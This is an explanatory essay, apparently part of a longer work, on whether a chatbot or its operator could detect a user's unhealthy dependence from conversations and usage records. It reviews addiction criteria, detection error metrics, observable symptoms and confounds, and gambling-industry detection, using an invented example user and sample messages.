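# Whether a Chatbot Can Detect Its User's Unhealthy Dependence from Conversation

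## What unhealthy dependence is, and what a detector would have to report

Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot is reliance that a person has trouble regulating and that harms their wellbeing, relationships or abilities, or interferes with their obligations. Researchers have mostly looked for it with questionnaires. The companies that run chatbots have the messages themselves and records of when, how often and for how long each person writes. Detecting dependence from conversation means inferring it from these messages and records, without an interview and usually without the person having raised the subject.

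Ordinary messages show the difficulty. Suppose that Ruth works nights as an ambulance dispatcher. When her shift ends at six in the morning, she opens a general-purpose chatbot and writes for about forty minutes. She goes over the calls that went badly and asks for help wording a message to her sister after a quarrel. One morning she writes, "You're the only one I can talk to at this hour," and a week later, "I told myself I'd skip today, and here I am."

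A friend who read these messages might feel reassured, because everybody Ruth knows is asleep at six, she has a stressful job to wind down from, she is trying to mend the quarrel, and the remark about skipping a day sounds like a joke. Another friend might read the same messages and worry that Ruth no longer answers calls in the afternoon, that she is losing forty minutes of sleep she needs, and that she has tried three times to stop. The messages fit both accounts because Ruth hasn't typed the facts that would distinguish them. Could a chatbot, or the company operating it, still tell which account is true, and how often would it be wrong?

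### Kinds of reliance

How often Ruth writes is easy to measure but is weak evidence about her condition. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) define problematic use, the addiction literature's term, as a pattern of use that someone struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. The definition doesn't include the amount of use. They also followed 114 adults for a year and found that strong motives of any kind for using AI predicted more problematic use later. What people used AI for, especially managing their feelings, accounted for more of that link than how often they used it. This result should be discounted somewhat because participants reported their purposes and problems in the same final survey. The questionnaire for problems, adapted from the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) of Yu and colleagues (2024), also covers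 turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, so some of the association is probably built into the measure.

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all modelled on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, which is less time than many programmers spend with a coding assistant, but his sleep and work suffered, and he ruminated about the idol when he was offline. Clinicians call harm to work, study, sleep, health or relationships functional impairment.

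Attachment is different again, because it concerns what a bond does for someone. In classic attachment theory, as summarised in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026), a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Ruth turns to the chatbot in distress, but nobody has observed whether she would miss it if she went a week without it. Liking the chatbot, enjoying its company or crediting it with feelings is not enough to count as attachment in this sense, and attachment itself can be harmless.

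Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or to manage feelings. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. A detector that treated emotional reliance as unhealthy dependence would therefore flag a very large number of people, many of whom are doing something sensible. Emotional overreliance is narrower. It is emotional reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. Ruth's "You're the only one I can talk to" would be a fair sign of exclusivity on its own, but she added "at this hour", which suggests that she can talk to other people at other times.

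Most writers consider addiction more severe than problematic use. For Vasiliu, addiction implies a more persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite bad consequences. Vasiliu places dependence between the two but describes it inconsistently, first as a felt need for the chatbot that need not involve lost control or clear impairment, and then as incorporating problematic use, which does involve impairment or distress. This inconsistency is typical of the field. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 empirical studies and found "dependence", "overreliance", "addiction" and "compulsive use" used interchangeably. One 2025 study in their set treats AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year holds that dependence generally does not reach the severity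 of addiction. Two detectors that both report "AI dependence" could therefore be identifying different groups of people.

Dagnino and colleagues find that one division holds up fairly well across the literature, between emotional dependence and dependence for tasks and decisions. A person can have both. Studies of emotional dependence link it to loneliness, anxious attachment and seeing the chatbot as warm. Studies of dependence for tasks link it to academic stress and trust in AI, and they agree on a different harm, an erosion of skills that becomes visible when the AI is unavailable.

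Young adults who call themselves dependent on chatbots often seem to mean that they rely on them for tasks. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, collected testimonials from 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 said they felt dependent. Respondents described dependence as a combination of chronic use, efficiency and delegation, and they worried about losing abilities and confidence. The dependent group's median response on whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings was 2 on a five-point scale of agreement, and existing measures did not classify them as dependent. If Ruth came to need the chatbot for every message to her sister, she might lose the ability to write them herself. A detector that looked only for signs of distress would miss this if she never craved the chatbot, hid her use of it or sounded lonely.

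Older research on how people use computers uses "reliance" somewhat differently. Suh and colleagues explain that the word there concerns whether someone rightly accepts or rejects a system's output on a given task. A driver who follows a bad route because the navigation system recommended it has overrelied in that sense, but may have no trouble putting the device away.

### The criteria inherited from gambling

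Most of the symptom lists researchers now apply to chatbots descend from work on gambling. In 1996 the psychologist Kimberly Young rewrote the psychiatric criteria for pathological gambling as eight questions about internet use. The questions covered preoccupation, needing more and more time online, failed efforts to stop, bad moods when cutting down, staying on longer than intended, risking relationships or opportunities, lying about use, and going online to escape problems or low mood. Five or more "yes" answers counted as addiction, and only personal use counted, not use for work. Her paper *Internet Addiction* used the questionnaire to sort people into 396 dependent and 100 nondependent users. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future* (van Rooij and Prause, 2014) found that, apart from the change of activity, Young's scheme differed notably from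 the gambling criteria only in leaving out the twelve-month period.

Her method proved easy to repeat. Take the criteria for an accepted addiction, change the noun, keep the cutoff.

Mark Griffiths, a psychologist who also came to the internet from gambling research, wanted a general account that would cover any behaviour. Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, sets out six components and counts a behaviour as an addiction when it shows all of them:

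- Salience: the activity becomes the most important one in the person's life and dominates thought, feeling and behaviour, even when the person is doing something else.
- Mood modification: the person gets a "buzz" from the activity, or a numbing sense of escape, and uses it to cope.
- Tolerance: it takes increasing amounts of the activity to produce the same effect on mood.
- Withdrawal: the person feels unpleasant states or physical effects, such as moodiness, irritability or the shakes, when unable to engage in it.
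- Conflict: the activity causes trouble with other people, with work and other interests, or within the person.
- Relapse: after a period of control the person returns to the earlier pattern, sometimes at full intensity straight away.

Griffiths deliberately leaves loss of control off the list and treats it as part of conflict, because some people, especially workaholics, seem addicted to something they have never tried to cut back on. A definition of unhealthy dependence that requires trouble regulating use could therefore exclude people who fit his model. For example, a contented user whose marriage is breaking down over the chatbot might fit the model even if it's unclear whether they could stop. Such a user would have no reason to write "here I am again".

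The fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5, 2013) narrowed the subject from the internet to games. Its nine criteria for internet gaming disorder are: preoccupation with games; withdrawal; tolerance; failed attempts to cut down; loss of interest in other activities; continued gaming despite knowing that it causes problems; deceiving others about the amount; gaming to escape or relieve a bad mood; and endangering or losing a relationship, job or opportunity through gaming. A person must meet five within a year. Griffiths, on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, holds that the nine criteria map directly onto the six components, and adds that the gaming must also cause clinically significant impairment. The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the manual, listed the condition to encourage research into whether it should be a recognised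 disorder. According to the association's fact sheet, the criteria cover only gaming, not general internet use or social media.

The World Health Organization went further and made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in the eleventh revision of its *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11). Its definition is shorter and leaves out tolerance, withdrawal and mood modification. It requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates it despite negative consequences. The pattern must be severe enough to cause significant impairment in personal, family, social, educational, occupational or other important areas of life. It must normally have been evident for at least twelve months, though a clinician may accept a shorter period if the symptoms are severe and all other requirements are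 met.

Neither manual recognises a disorder of chatbot use, as Vasiliu notes, but a detector would need very different evidence to apply each definition. Someone who kept reading Ruth's messages might find evidence relevant to several of the DSM-5 items within weeks. Under the ICD-11 definition, no single conversation could be enough, however alarming, unless Ruth described a year of her life in it. The detector would also need to learn about her work and family, as well as her use of the chatbot.

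### Whether chatbot addiction exists

Researchers who adapt these criteria to chatbots cite people who describe themselves in similar terms. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 334 Reddit posts with Griffiths's six components and sorted the cases into three types: escapist roleplays, pseudosocial companions and epistemic rabbit holes (compulsive question-asking). UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the university's account of the work, says that these patterns are affecting people's daily lives and that chatbot design may be partly to blame. Shen and colleagues respond to the objection that none of these people has a diagnosis by arguing that undiagnosed problems also harm users.

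That reply is fair but limited. The posts show that some people experience their chatbot use as an addiction and can describe it in detail, but they don't show how common this is, and no clinician examined the posters. The posters had come forward to talk about excessive use, so it is not surprising that their accounts resemble the literature on it.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They think the scales repeat an old mistake by treating an everyday behaviour as a disorder. They argue that before calling a behaviour addictive, researchers must show convincingly that people have trouble controlling it, that it distresses them, and that it has bad consequences and impairs their daily functioning. In their view, research on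 chatbots has not shown this.

Researchers have made this argument about other technologies. Van Rooij and Prause reviewed the criteria for internet addiction one at a time. They considered preoccupation a weak sign of pathology because an intense hobby produces it too. They also saw no reason to treat going online to feel better as a symptom if it works, and cited women with cancer who had found support there. They compared calling someone addicted to the internet to calling a problem drinker addicted to a liquor store. Andrew Przybylski and colleagues tested the argument more directly in *Internet Gaming Disorder*. They found strong evidence linking the DSM-5 criteria to how engaged people were with games, but decidedly mixed links to physical, social and mental health. Criteria can therefore identify enthusiasts without identifying people who are worse off. The PCUS has done a little better,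 since Yu and colleagues found that higher scores went with depression and psychological distress, but this correlation cannot show whether chatbot use caused the distress or followed from it.

Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, a persistent critic of the addiction model, proposed the compensatory internet use model, which traces excessive use to needs that the rest of life is not meeting. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents and AI, treats it as the main alternative to the addiction model. In 2017 Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues argued in the journal *Addiction* for strict criteria, so that scientists would not mistake ordinary habits for disorders. If his model fits Ruth, the concern is that she has nobody to talk to after a bad night and uses the chatbot to cope with that.

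The most recent review of the evidence reaches a conclusion close to the sceptics'. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured. As Dolan reports, they concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to disorder. Twelve studies are a small basis for a general conclusion, and two were preprints. The reviewers do not claim to have found every relevant study, and the logs of their original database search had been lost. Their review also does not show that such an addiction is absent.

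Much of the disagreement is over the word "addiction". Griffiths distinguishes primary addiction, in which a person loves the activity itself, from secondary addiction, in which the person uses the activity to deal with some other problem. Secondary addiction looks much like what Kardefelt-Winther calls compensation, so the two researchers could agree on every fact about Ruth and still disagree about whether to call her addicted.

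A detector doesn't need the word "addiction". Someone who has trouble regulating their use and is harmed by it has a problem whatever it is called, and that combination is close to what Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say the evidence would have to show. Their objection does matter for the choice of markers, the observable features of messages or records that a detector takes as signs of dependence. Salience, mood modification and rising use are all common in people who are fine. A detector that relied on them would mostly flag enthusiastic users, much as the gaming criteria seem to have done. Evidence of failed control and harm ought to count for more, even though people mention these less often.

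### Who would be watching

The chatbot itself could make the judgement while it replies, using the current conversation and anything a memory feature has kept from earlier ones. Unlike any other observer, it can also ask the user questions. It might learn more by asking Ruth how she has been sleeping than by reading a month of her transcripts. But it has to reply within seconds, and since Ruth may depend on the chatbot, its question also adds another turn to her conversation with it.

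A separate classifier is a program, often another language model with written instructions, that reads transcripts and gives each a label or score without taking part in the conversation. An operator can run the same instructions over a million conversations and count the results, which makes the classifier useful for research as well as monitoring. But it usually reads each conversation alone, so it may not connect the morning when Ruth says she meant to skip a day with the morning when she calls the chatbot the only one she can talk to.

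The company can also analyse account records, which show when each session (one continuous period of use) takes place, how long it lasts, how many days in a row the person uses the chatbot, and how their use changes over months. Suh and colleagues note that operators can infer from their logs both how much people use a system and what they use it for. The ICD-11 definition requires a lasting pattern, and account records are the natural place to look for one, but they are easy to misread. Ruth's record would show a session at six every morning, five days a week, for months. An analyst who did not know about the night shift might think that she cannot sleep, or that she reaches for the chatbot before getting out of bed.

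A company could combine all of these. Whichever it chose, a detector would need to report more than a bare verdict of "dependent". The report would need to specify whether the finding is about a message, a conversation or a user. A message that expresses craving, a conversation full of distress and a user with a lasting problem are separate findings, and inferring one from another can be wrong. The report would also need to include the kind of reliance, the period that the evidence covers, and which parts of the definition the evidence supports. Somebody could check and act on a statement like "This user described failed attempts to cut down in four conversations since March; nothing on sleep, work or relationships". That statement also makes clear the lack of evidence of harm, which is usually much scarcer than evidence of use.

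### How to count a detector's mistakes

To find out how often a detector errs, researchers need a reference standard, which is an independent measure of who is dependent. As an invented example, suppose they have one and test a detector on 1,000 users, 100 of whom are dependent. A flag means that the detector has judged a user to be dependent.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
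| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of users who have the condition (here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (810 out of 900, or 90%). Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are true cases (80 out of 170, or about 47%).

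So even a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is wrong about more than half of the people it flags. Specificity is the share of healthy users that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Precision, the share of flagged users who are actually dependent, also depends on prevalence and falls as dependence gets rarer.

Overall accuracy hides all of this. The detector in the table is right about 890 of the 1,000 users, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 900. Computer scientists therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

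F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.59 for the table, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector must do well on both to get a good score. A detector that flagged all 1,000 users would have perfect recall but only 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, while the F1 score is 0.18.

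F1 leaves out the 810 people whom the detector correctly left alone, and it weights precision and recall equally, though one may matter more. It can also hide the effect of changing the threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a user is flagged. Suppose the company sets a stricter threshold, and the detector now flags 50 of the dependent users and only 18 of the others. Precision rises to 74% and recall drops to 50%. The detector now wrongly flags 18 healthy people instead of 90, but misses 50 dependent users instead of 20. F1 stays at about 0.60, so a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell the two settings apart.

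## Which symptoms leave traces in messages or usage records

Some symptoms of addiction leave much more evidence than others with the company that runs a chatbot. The company has a record of when a user relapses, because relapsing means opening the chatbot again. But it has no record of a user lying to their partner about how long they spend on it unless the user mentions the lie in a message.

Most detailed descriptions of these symptoms in chatbot users come from Reddit. Of the 334 posts and comments that Shen and colleagues analysed, 197 described symptoms. Among those, 55% described preoccupation, 32% conflict with the rest of life, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% using the chatbot to change a mood. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) draws on 318 posts by self-described 13- to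 17-year-olds on the forum for Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examined 2,428 posts from two forums, one of them r/ChatbotAddiction, and found that trouble regulating use was the most common subject.

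The researchers found the 318 Character.AI posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", and most people who post about themselves on r/ChatbotAddiction presumably suspect a problem already. The percentages therefore leave out users who have never wondered about their own use. The posters were also writing to other people, and a teenager may tell strangers on Reddit that they keep deleting the app but never tell the character they talk to. The researchers paraphrased most quotations to protect the posters, so a list of keywords built from them would be unreliable.

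The table sets out ten symptoms. Its sample messages are invented.

| Symptom | What a user might write | What only timestamps or several sessions would show | What would never reach the company | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | "I was planning this scene all through my shift" | Short visits scattered through the day; a story resumed on waking | Thinking about the chatbot while doing something else | An absorbing hobby, such as writing a novel |
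| Mood regulation | "Awful day. Say something kind" | Visits that cluster around bad days | Whether the relief lasts, and what else the person does to cope | Ordinary comfort-seeking; bereavement |
| Tolerance | "The old stories don't do it for me any more" | More visits, threads and kinds of request over months | Whether the same use has less effect than before | A new job; learning what the product can do |
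| Withdrawal | "I was climbing the walls while you were down" | Repeated login attempts in an outage; a return within minutes | Restlessness or low mood while away | A deadline |
| Loss of control | "I said ten minutes and now it's 3 a.m." | Sessions that restart soon after a goodbye | When the person meant to stop | Insomnia; an interesting problem |
| Failed attempts to stop | "I'm back. I lasted four days" | Repeated gaps; subscriptions cancelled and renewed | Private resolutions; a new account under another name | Holidays; exams; saving money |
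| Conflict and neglected obligations | "I should be revising, but carry on" | Use during lessons or working hours | Missed deadlines, quarrels, falling grades | A free period; a job that involves the chatbot |
| Displaced relationships | "I'd rather stay in with you tonight" | Use that spreads into evenings and weekends; friends who drop out of the conversation | Unanswered calls and declined invitations | A move to a new city; bereavement; illness |
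| Concealment | "My mum nearly saw this" | Chats deleted straight after each session | What the person tells their family | Ordinary privacy; an unsafe home |
| Continued use despite harm | "I failed the module over this and I'm still here" | Steady use after the person has described a harm | Harms the person never mentions; what caused them | Using the chatbot to cope with the harm |

### Preoccupation, mood and rising use

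Preoccupation was the symptom that Shen and colleagues found most often, but much of it happens in the user's head. In the larger study by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user did well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. A log would contain nothing from those lessons, and the user's grades would not have revealed a problem. Preoccupation is easier to notice in people who bring their plans back to the chatbot, such as the Reddit user who kept thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started. But novelists think about unfinished books in much the same way, so this does not by itself show dependence.

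Mood regulation leaves many traces in messages, because users ask the chatbot for comfort directly. One teenager wrote that they used Character.AI's bots mainly to be comforted and told that the bots believed in them. But emotional reliance is so common that such requests are weak evidence of unhealthy dependence. Evidence that the person has lost other ways of coping would be a better marker. One participant in the survey by Milton and colleagues felt that they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better whenever they had a big emotion such as anxiety. Saying "I have to" is stronger evidence than saying "it helps", though people also say "I have to" about ordinary habits such as drinking coffee.

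Tolerance should be the easiest symptom to measure when it appears as more time spent, because every company can count hours. Some of the Reddit users Shen and colleagues studied mentioned spending more time with chatbots, but more often their use had broadened. They opened more threads, gave the chatbot a wider range of tasks, or went to it for new kinds of support. The researchers suggest that this broadening may itself be a form of tolerance, and they cite earlier work in which gamers seldom described tolerance as needing more time.

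That may be right, but people also use any general-purpose tool more broadly as they learn it. A person who starts with recipes and moves on to tax questions and birthday speeches has found out what the product can do. Only the user can report that the same amount of use no longer has the effect it once did.

Among the young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey, those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. The dependent group said their use had increased a lot, and the others said theirs had increased a little. Session length did not distinguish the groups. A detector that flagged long sessions would therefore have missed most of what set the dependent group apart, and one that counted how often people used the chatbot might have done better. But part of the result is probably circular, because the participants counted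 chronic use as part of dependence.

### Losing control and trying to stop

Loss of control means acting against one's own intentions, and timestamps show only the actions. A three-hour session looks the same whether the user set aside the evening for it or meant to stop after ten minutes. Evidence of the intention has to come from the user's own words. Ruth's "I told myself I'd skip today, and here I am" is better evidence of loss of control than her whole login history, even if she was joking.

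Failed attempts to stop should leave better evidence, because users act on their accounts both when they quit and when they return. One Reddit user had tried to give up ChatGPT by repeatedly deleting their account and chats. A teenager wrote that they had deleted Character.AI countless times and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Another user described reinstalling a favourite chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room, role-playing for the full 25 minutes, then feeling guilty and sick and uninstalling it.

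The company might hold very little evidence of this, especially when someone tries to quit thoroughly. Removing an app from a phone usually leaves the account in place, so the waiting-room episode could appear as one 25-minute session after a quiet spell. Deleting the account is a clearer sign, but the person may come back under a new email address and look like a new customer. If the company also erased the old chats at the user's request, it erased the evidence of the earlier attempt.

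Gaps in use can have happier explanations too. In 18 of the 318 posts that Namvarpour and colleagues read, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do. In another 17, they said they had left because the service had become too censored or dull. One person in Zhu and colleagues' study described about a year of dependence, then a reply from the bot so upsetting that it might be the turning point. If the person did leave, the log would show a bad reply followed by no more messages, much like a dissatisfied customer's log.

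### Withdrawal happens while the person is away

A person in withdrawal is by definition not using the chatbot, so the company can't see it happen. The company can learn about the withdrawal afterwards if the user describes it, or infer it from complaints and from how quickly the user comes back.

A small diary study gives some idea of what the company misses. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. The ten who completed the study wrote in an online diary when they felt the urge to use one, and produced 200 entries. They described frustration and anxiety. They postponed tasks, accepted worse writing from themselves and found web searches tiresome. A chatbot's logs would have contained only a four-day gap, perhaps followed by a burst of work, since one participant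 said that they had been putting things off and should start now that the study was over. The logs of someone returning from a holiday would show the same pattern.

It's also unclear whether these ten people were in withdrawal in the clinical sense. One compared working without a language model to living without a dishwasher, which is the inconvenience anybody feels after losing a useful tool. Even a company that could observe its users while they were away would have to decide what counts as withdrawal rather than annoyance.

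Later reports are sometimes explicit, as when a teenager wrote of feeling "really anxious every time I'm not online". Others are easy to misread. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, includes a user who finds that their companion seems a little different each time they return after time away. The user was complaining that the companion's personality drifts, but a detector might take the comment as a sign that the separation was painful.

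Outages and model changes are more informative in one respect, because they cut off or alter access for many people at once, whether or not anyone wanted a break. One user in the larger Namvarpour study had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases in which companies shut down, restricted or changed a companion between February 2023 and May 2026, and compares Reddit discussions before and after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change took away more of what sustained the relationship.

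These are averages over communities, so they cannot identify a dependent user. They also come from Reddit, because people locked out of a chatbot can't type their distress into it. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that users were already documented to have reacted badly to. Some distress was therefore to be expected in their cases, and the study can't show how often routine updates hurt anyone.

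When a model changes while the service continues, a company may receive the complaints directly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the #Keep4o protests, which followed OpenAI's removal of the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Some users described losing a friend. It is doubtful that this counts as withdrawal, because grieving for a particular companion is different from craving a chatbot. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users of Replika, a companion app, estimated how they would feel about losing various things. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology in the comparison, but not to be noticeably more disappointed. They expected to mourn only a beloved pet more. A person who craves an activity might accept a substitute. One user in the larger Namvarpour study wrote that they could recreate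 their character on another service but it would not feel like the same companion, which sounds much more like mourning.

The remaining symptom is a rapid return after an outage. A company can record how often someone tries to log in during the outage and how soon they return once the service is back. A person in distress would try often and return quickly, but so would a student with an essay due at noon.

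### Harm that happens elsewhere

Most definitions require harm, which mostly happens where the chatbot can't observe it. One teenager wrote about using Character.AI through break and lunch and skipping classes for it. The company might have had records of that user's weekday sessions but no timetable to compare them with. Another user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people while using a chatbot almost every day. That frequency is unremarkable, and the use was a problem because of what the user gave up.

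When chatbot use displaces a relationship, the person displaced can see it more easily than the company can. One teenager regretted no longer answering the friend who had first shown them Character.AI. The friend could have noticed within a week. The company could notice only if the teenager mentioned the friend, or if a detector tracked the people a user talks about and registered that one no longer came up. But people stop mentioning friends for many reasons, even when the friendship is fine.

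Concealment may be visible only in conversations with the chatbot, because chatbot use is usually what the person is hiding. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a script for a simulated dependent user, in which one line describes panic when a roommate almost saw the conversation. Researchers wrote that line, so it shows only how they expect dependence to sound. Real posters describe something similar. One teenager said they never talked about how much they used Character.AI because they knew they would be judged, and 18 of the 318 posts expressed shame.

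But wanting privacy is often healthy. In the larger Namvarpour study, one user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person, and learned something important about themselves. A teenager in that position might delete every chat and panic when a parent approaches without being dependent on the chatbot.

Continued use despite harm is the hardest symptom in the table to detect. A detector would need evidence that the harm occurred, that the person knew about it, and that they carried on, and these facts are unlikely to appear in the same conversation. It would also need some reason to think the chatbot caused the harm. One teenager used Character.AI only occasionally at first, then every day once they began to sink into depression. In that account, the low mood came before the heavy use, which may then have made it worse.

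*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) codes emotional overreliance and relational harm separately. It defines emotional overreliance as a pattern in how someone uses a companion, and relational harm as an adverse consequence that arises within or through the relationship. Either can occur without the other. A detector built on this division could report that a user keeps seeking reassurance and has mentioned no harm, without judging whether any has occurred.

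### Other explanations for the same traces

Role-play is the most troublesome confound. If a user's character tells a vampire that she cannot live without him, the sentence is fiction, but it would match almost any list of phrases that signal dependence. Nguyen and colleagues had 155 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and removed 41 because they contained only storytelling. The lead authors did this by hand, which no company could do for millions of conversations.

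However, excluding role-play would miss real cases. Escapist role-play was the most common of the three types of self-described addiction that Shen and colleagues identified, with 125 entries against 86 and 13 for the other two. One user in the larger Namvarpour study also found it easier to describe their panic through a role-play scene than to explain it to someone directly. A detector has to read fiction to catch such cases, but if it takes the fiction literally, it will also flag users who are only playing a part, such as a vampire's girlfriend.

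The other main confounds concern who is using the account and what is happening in their life:

- Shift work moves a person's whole day, as it does Ruth's.
- Insomnia produces long sessions at 3 a.m. The user may be awake because of the chatbot, or may have opened it because they were already awake.
- Bereavement can bring nightly conversations, a sudden rise in use, fewer mentions of friends and the remark that nobody else understands. A widower might produce all of these for several months and then need the chatbot less.
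- Disability can make constant use sensible. If someone with limited speech uses a chatbot to write every message, "I can't manage without it" is an accurate description of an aid.
- Shared accounts merge several people. A family of four on one subscription has long hours and a widening range of requests, which looks like tolerance.

None of these circumstances rules out dependence. A night-shift worker can be dependent, and a bereaved person may be at particular risk. But these circumstances do make the same record weaker evidence of dependence than it first appears.

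Splitting use between products causes the opposite mistake, because each company sees only part of the pattern. One participant in the diary study who wanted another perspective preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok, a rival chatbot, over asking a person. Six of the 318 Character.AI posts described trying similar sites. In the larger Namvarpour study, one user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, and another built their own version of a platform because they could not bear to wait for access to return. That last user may have been among the most dependent people in the study, but the original company could see only that they had stopped logging in.

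Researchers have had little chance to test how well the cross-session traces in the table would work. Only 63 of the participants in Nguyen and colleagues' dataset had usable timestamps, and half of those had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a relapse.

### Task dependence

Someone who depends on a chatbot for tasks and decisions leaves different traces, and few of them are emotional. Only five of the 74 young adults who called themselves dependent in Milton and colleagues' survey used chatbots for companionship. Respondents described handing over decisions and work. One asked a chatbot where to eat, another felt the need to consult one before making a decision, and a third could not start a project without brainstorming with AI first. A programmer who used to write all their own code now mostly reviewed what the chatbot wrote, and felt their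 skills declining.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found similar requests. Some users repeatedly asked "what should I say" over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in one conversation, and accepted the romantic messages Claude wrote for them with little or no change. Others asked permission for basic decisions or told Claude that it knew better than they did. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not tell whether a person came back with the same request the next day or had written their own messages a year earlier.

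Change over time is more useful evidence. Suppose that in January Ruth pastes in her own draft of a message to her sister and asks whether it sounds too sharp. By June she pastes in her sister's message and types "reply to this". She no longer writes a first draft, at least not where the company can see it. A program with access to both requests could easily compare them.

The chatbot still couldn't tell whether Ruth has lost the ability to write to her sister or has just stopped bothering. As with withdrawal, the loss would show when the chatbot is unavailable. One participant in the diary study had never done a certain coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that they could. They said they would have declined to take part if such an assignment had been due during the study's four days. People can avoid finding out what they can no longer do, which leaves no failure to record.

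Delegation also has many ordinary causes. One student's professor had told them to use a language model to get the paperwork over with. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower people, citing those who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A dyslexic user who never writes a first draft may be getting more done than ever.

A detector that looks for emotional language would miss nearly all of this, because the messages are requests like "fix this", "which one should I pick" and "write it for me". One respondent in the survey by Milton and colleagues knew someone who could not communicate with others without first asking a chatbot what to say. That person's messages to the chatbot might be short, polite and calm.

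## What gambling accounts and phone logs have shown about detecting addiction from behaviour

Online gambling companies record every bet, deposit and withdrawal on a customer's account. For more than a decade, they have used these records to try to identify customers with a gambling problem, a task much like the one a chatbot company would face. In some places the law requires them to try. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, count at least 11 European countries with legal provisions or principles on operators' duty of care, though most leave the method to the operator. The Dutch regulator does list signals to monitor, such as gambling for more than six hours in a 24-hour period.

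### Building a gambling detector

Gambling accounts record a long list of transactions, such as a €50 deposit at 21:14 and a €2 bet at 21:15. Programs turn this list into features, which are numbers that describe each customer, such as deposits per session or days of gambling in the past month. Researchers have to choose how to define even a simple feature. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, put two bets in the same session if they fell within 15 minutes of each other. Other features are indirect measures of a motive that researchers can't observe. For example, gamblers who "chase" keep betting to win back their losses. To measure chasing, Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, counted how often a customer made three deposits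 within 12 hours, or deposited money less than an hour after placing a bet.

Researchers also need a label for each customer, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Many take it from the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-item questionnaire on matters such as borrowing money to gamble and feeling guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. Other researchers use something the customer did, such as asking the company to bar them.

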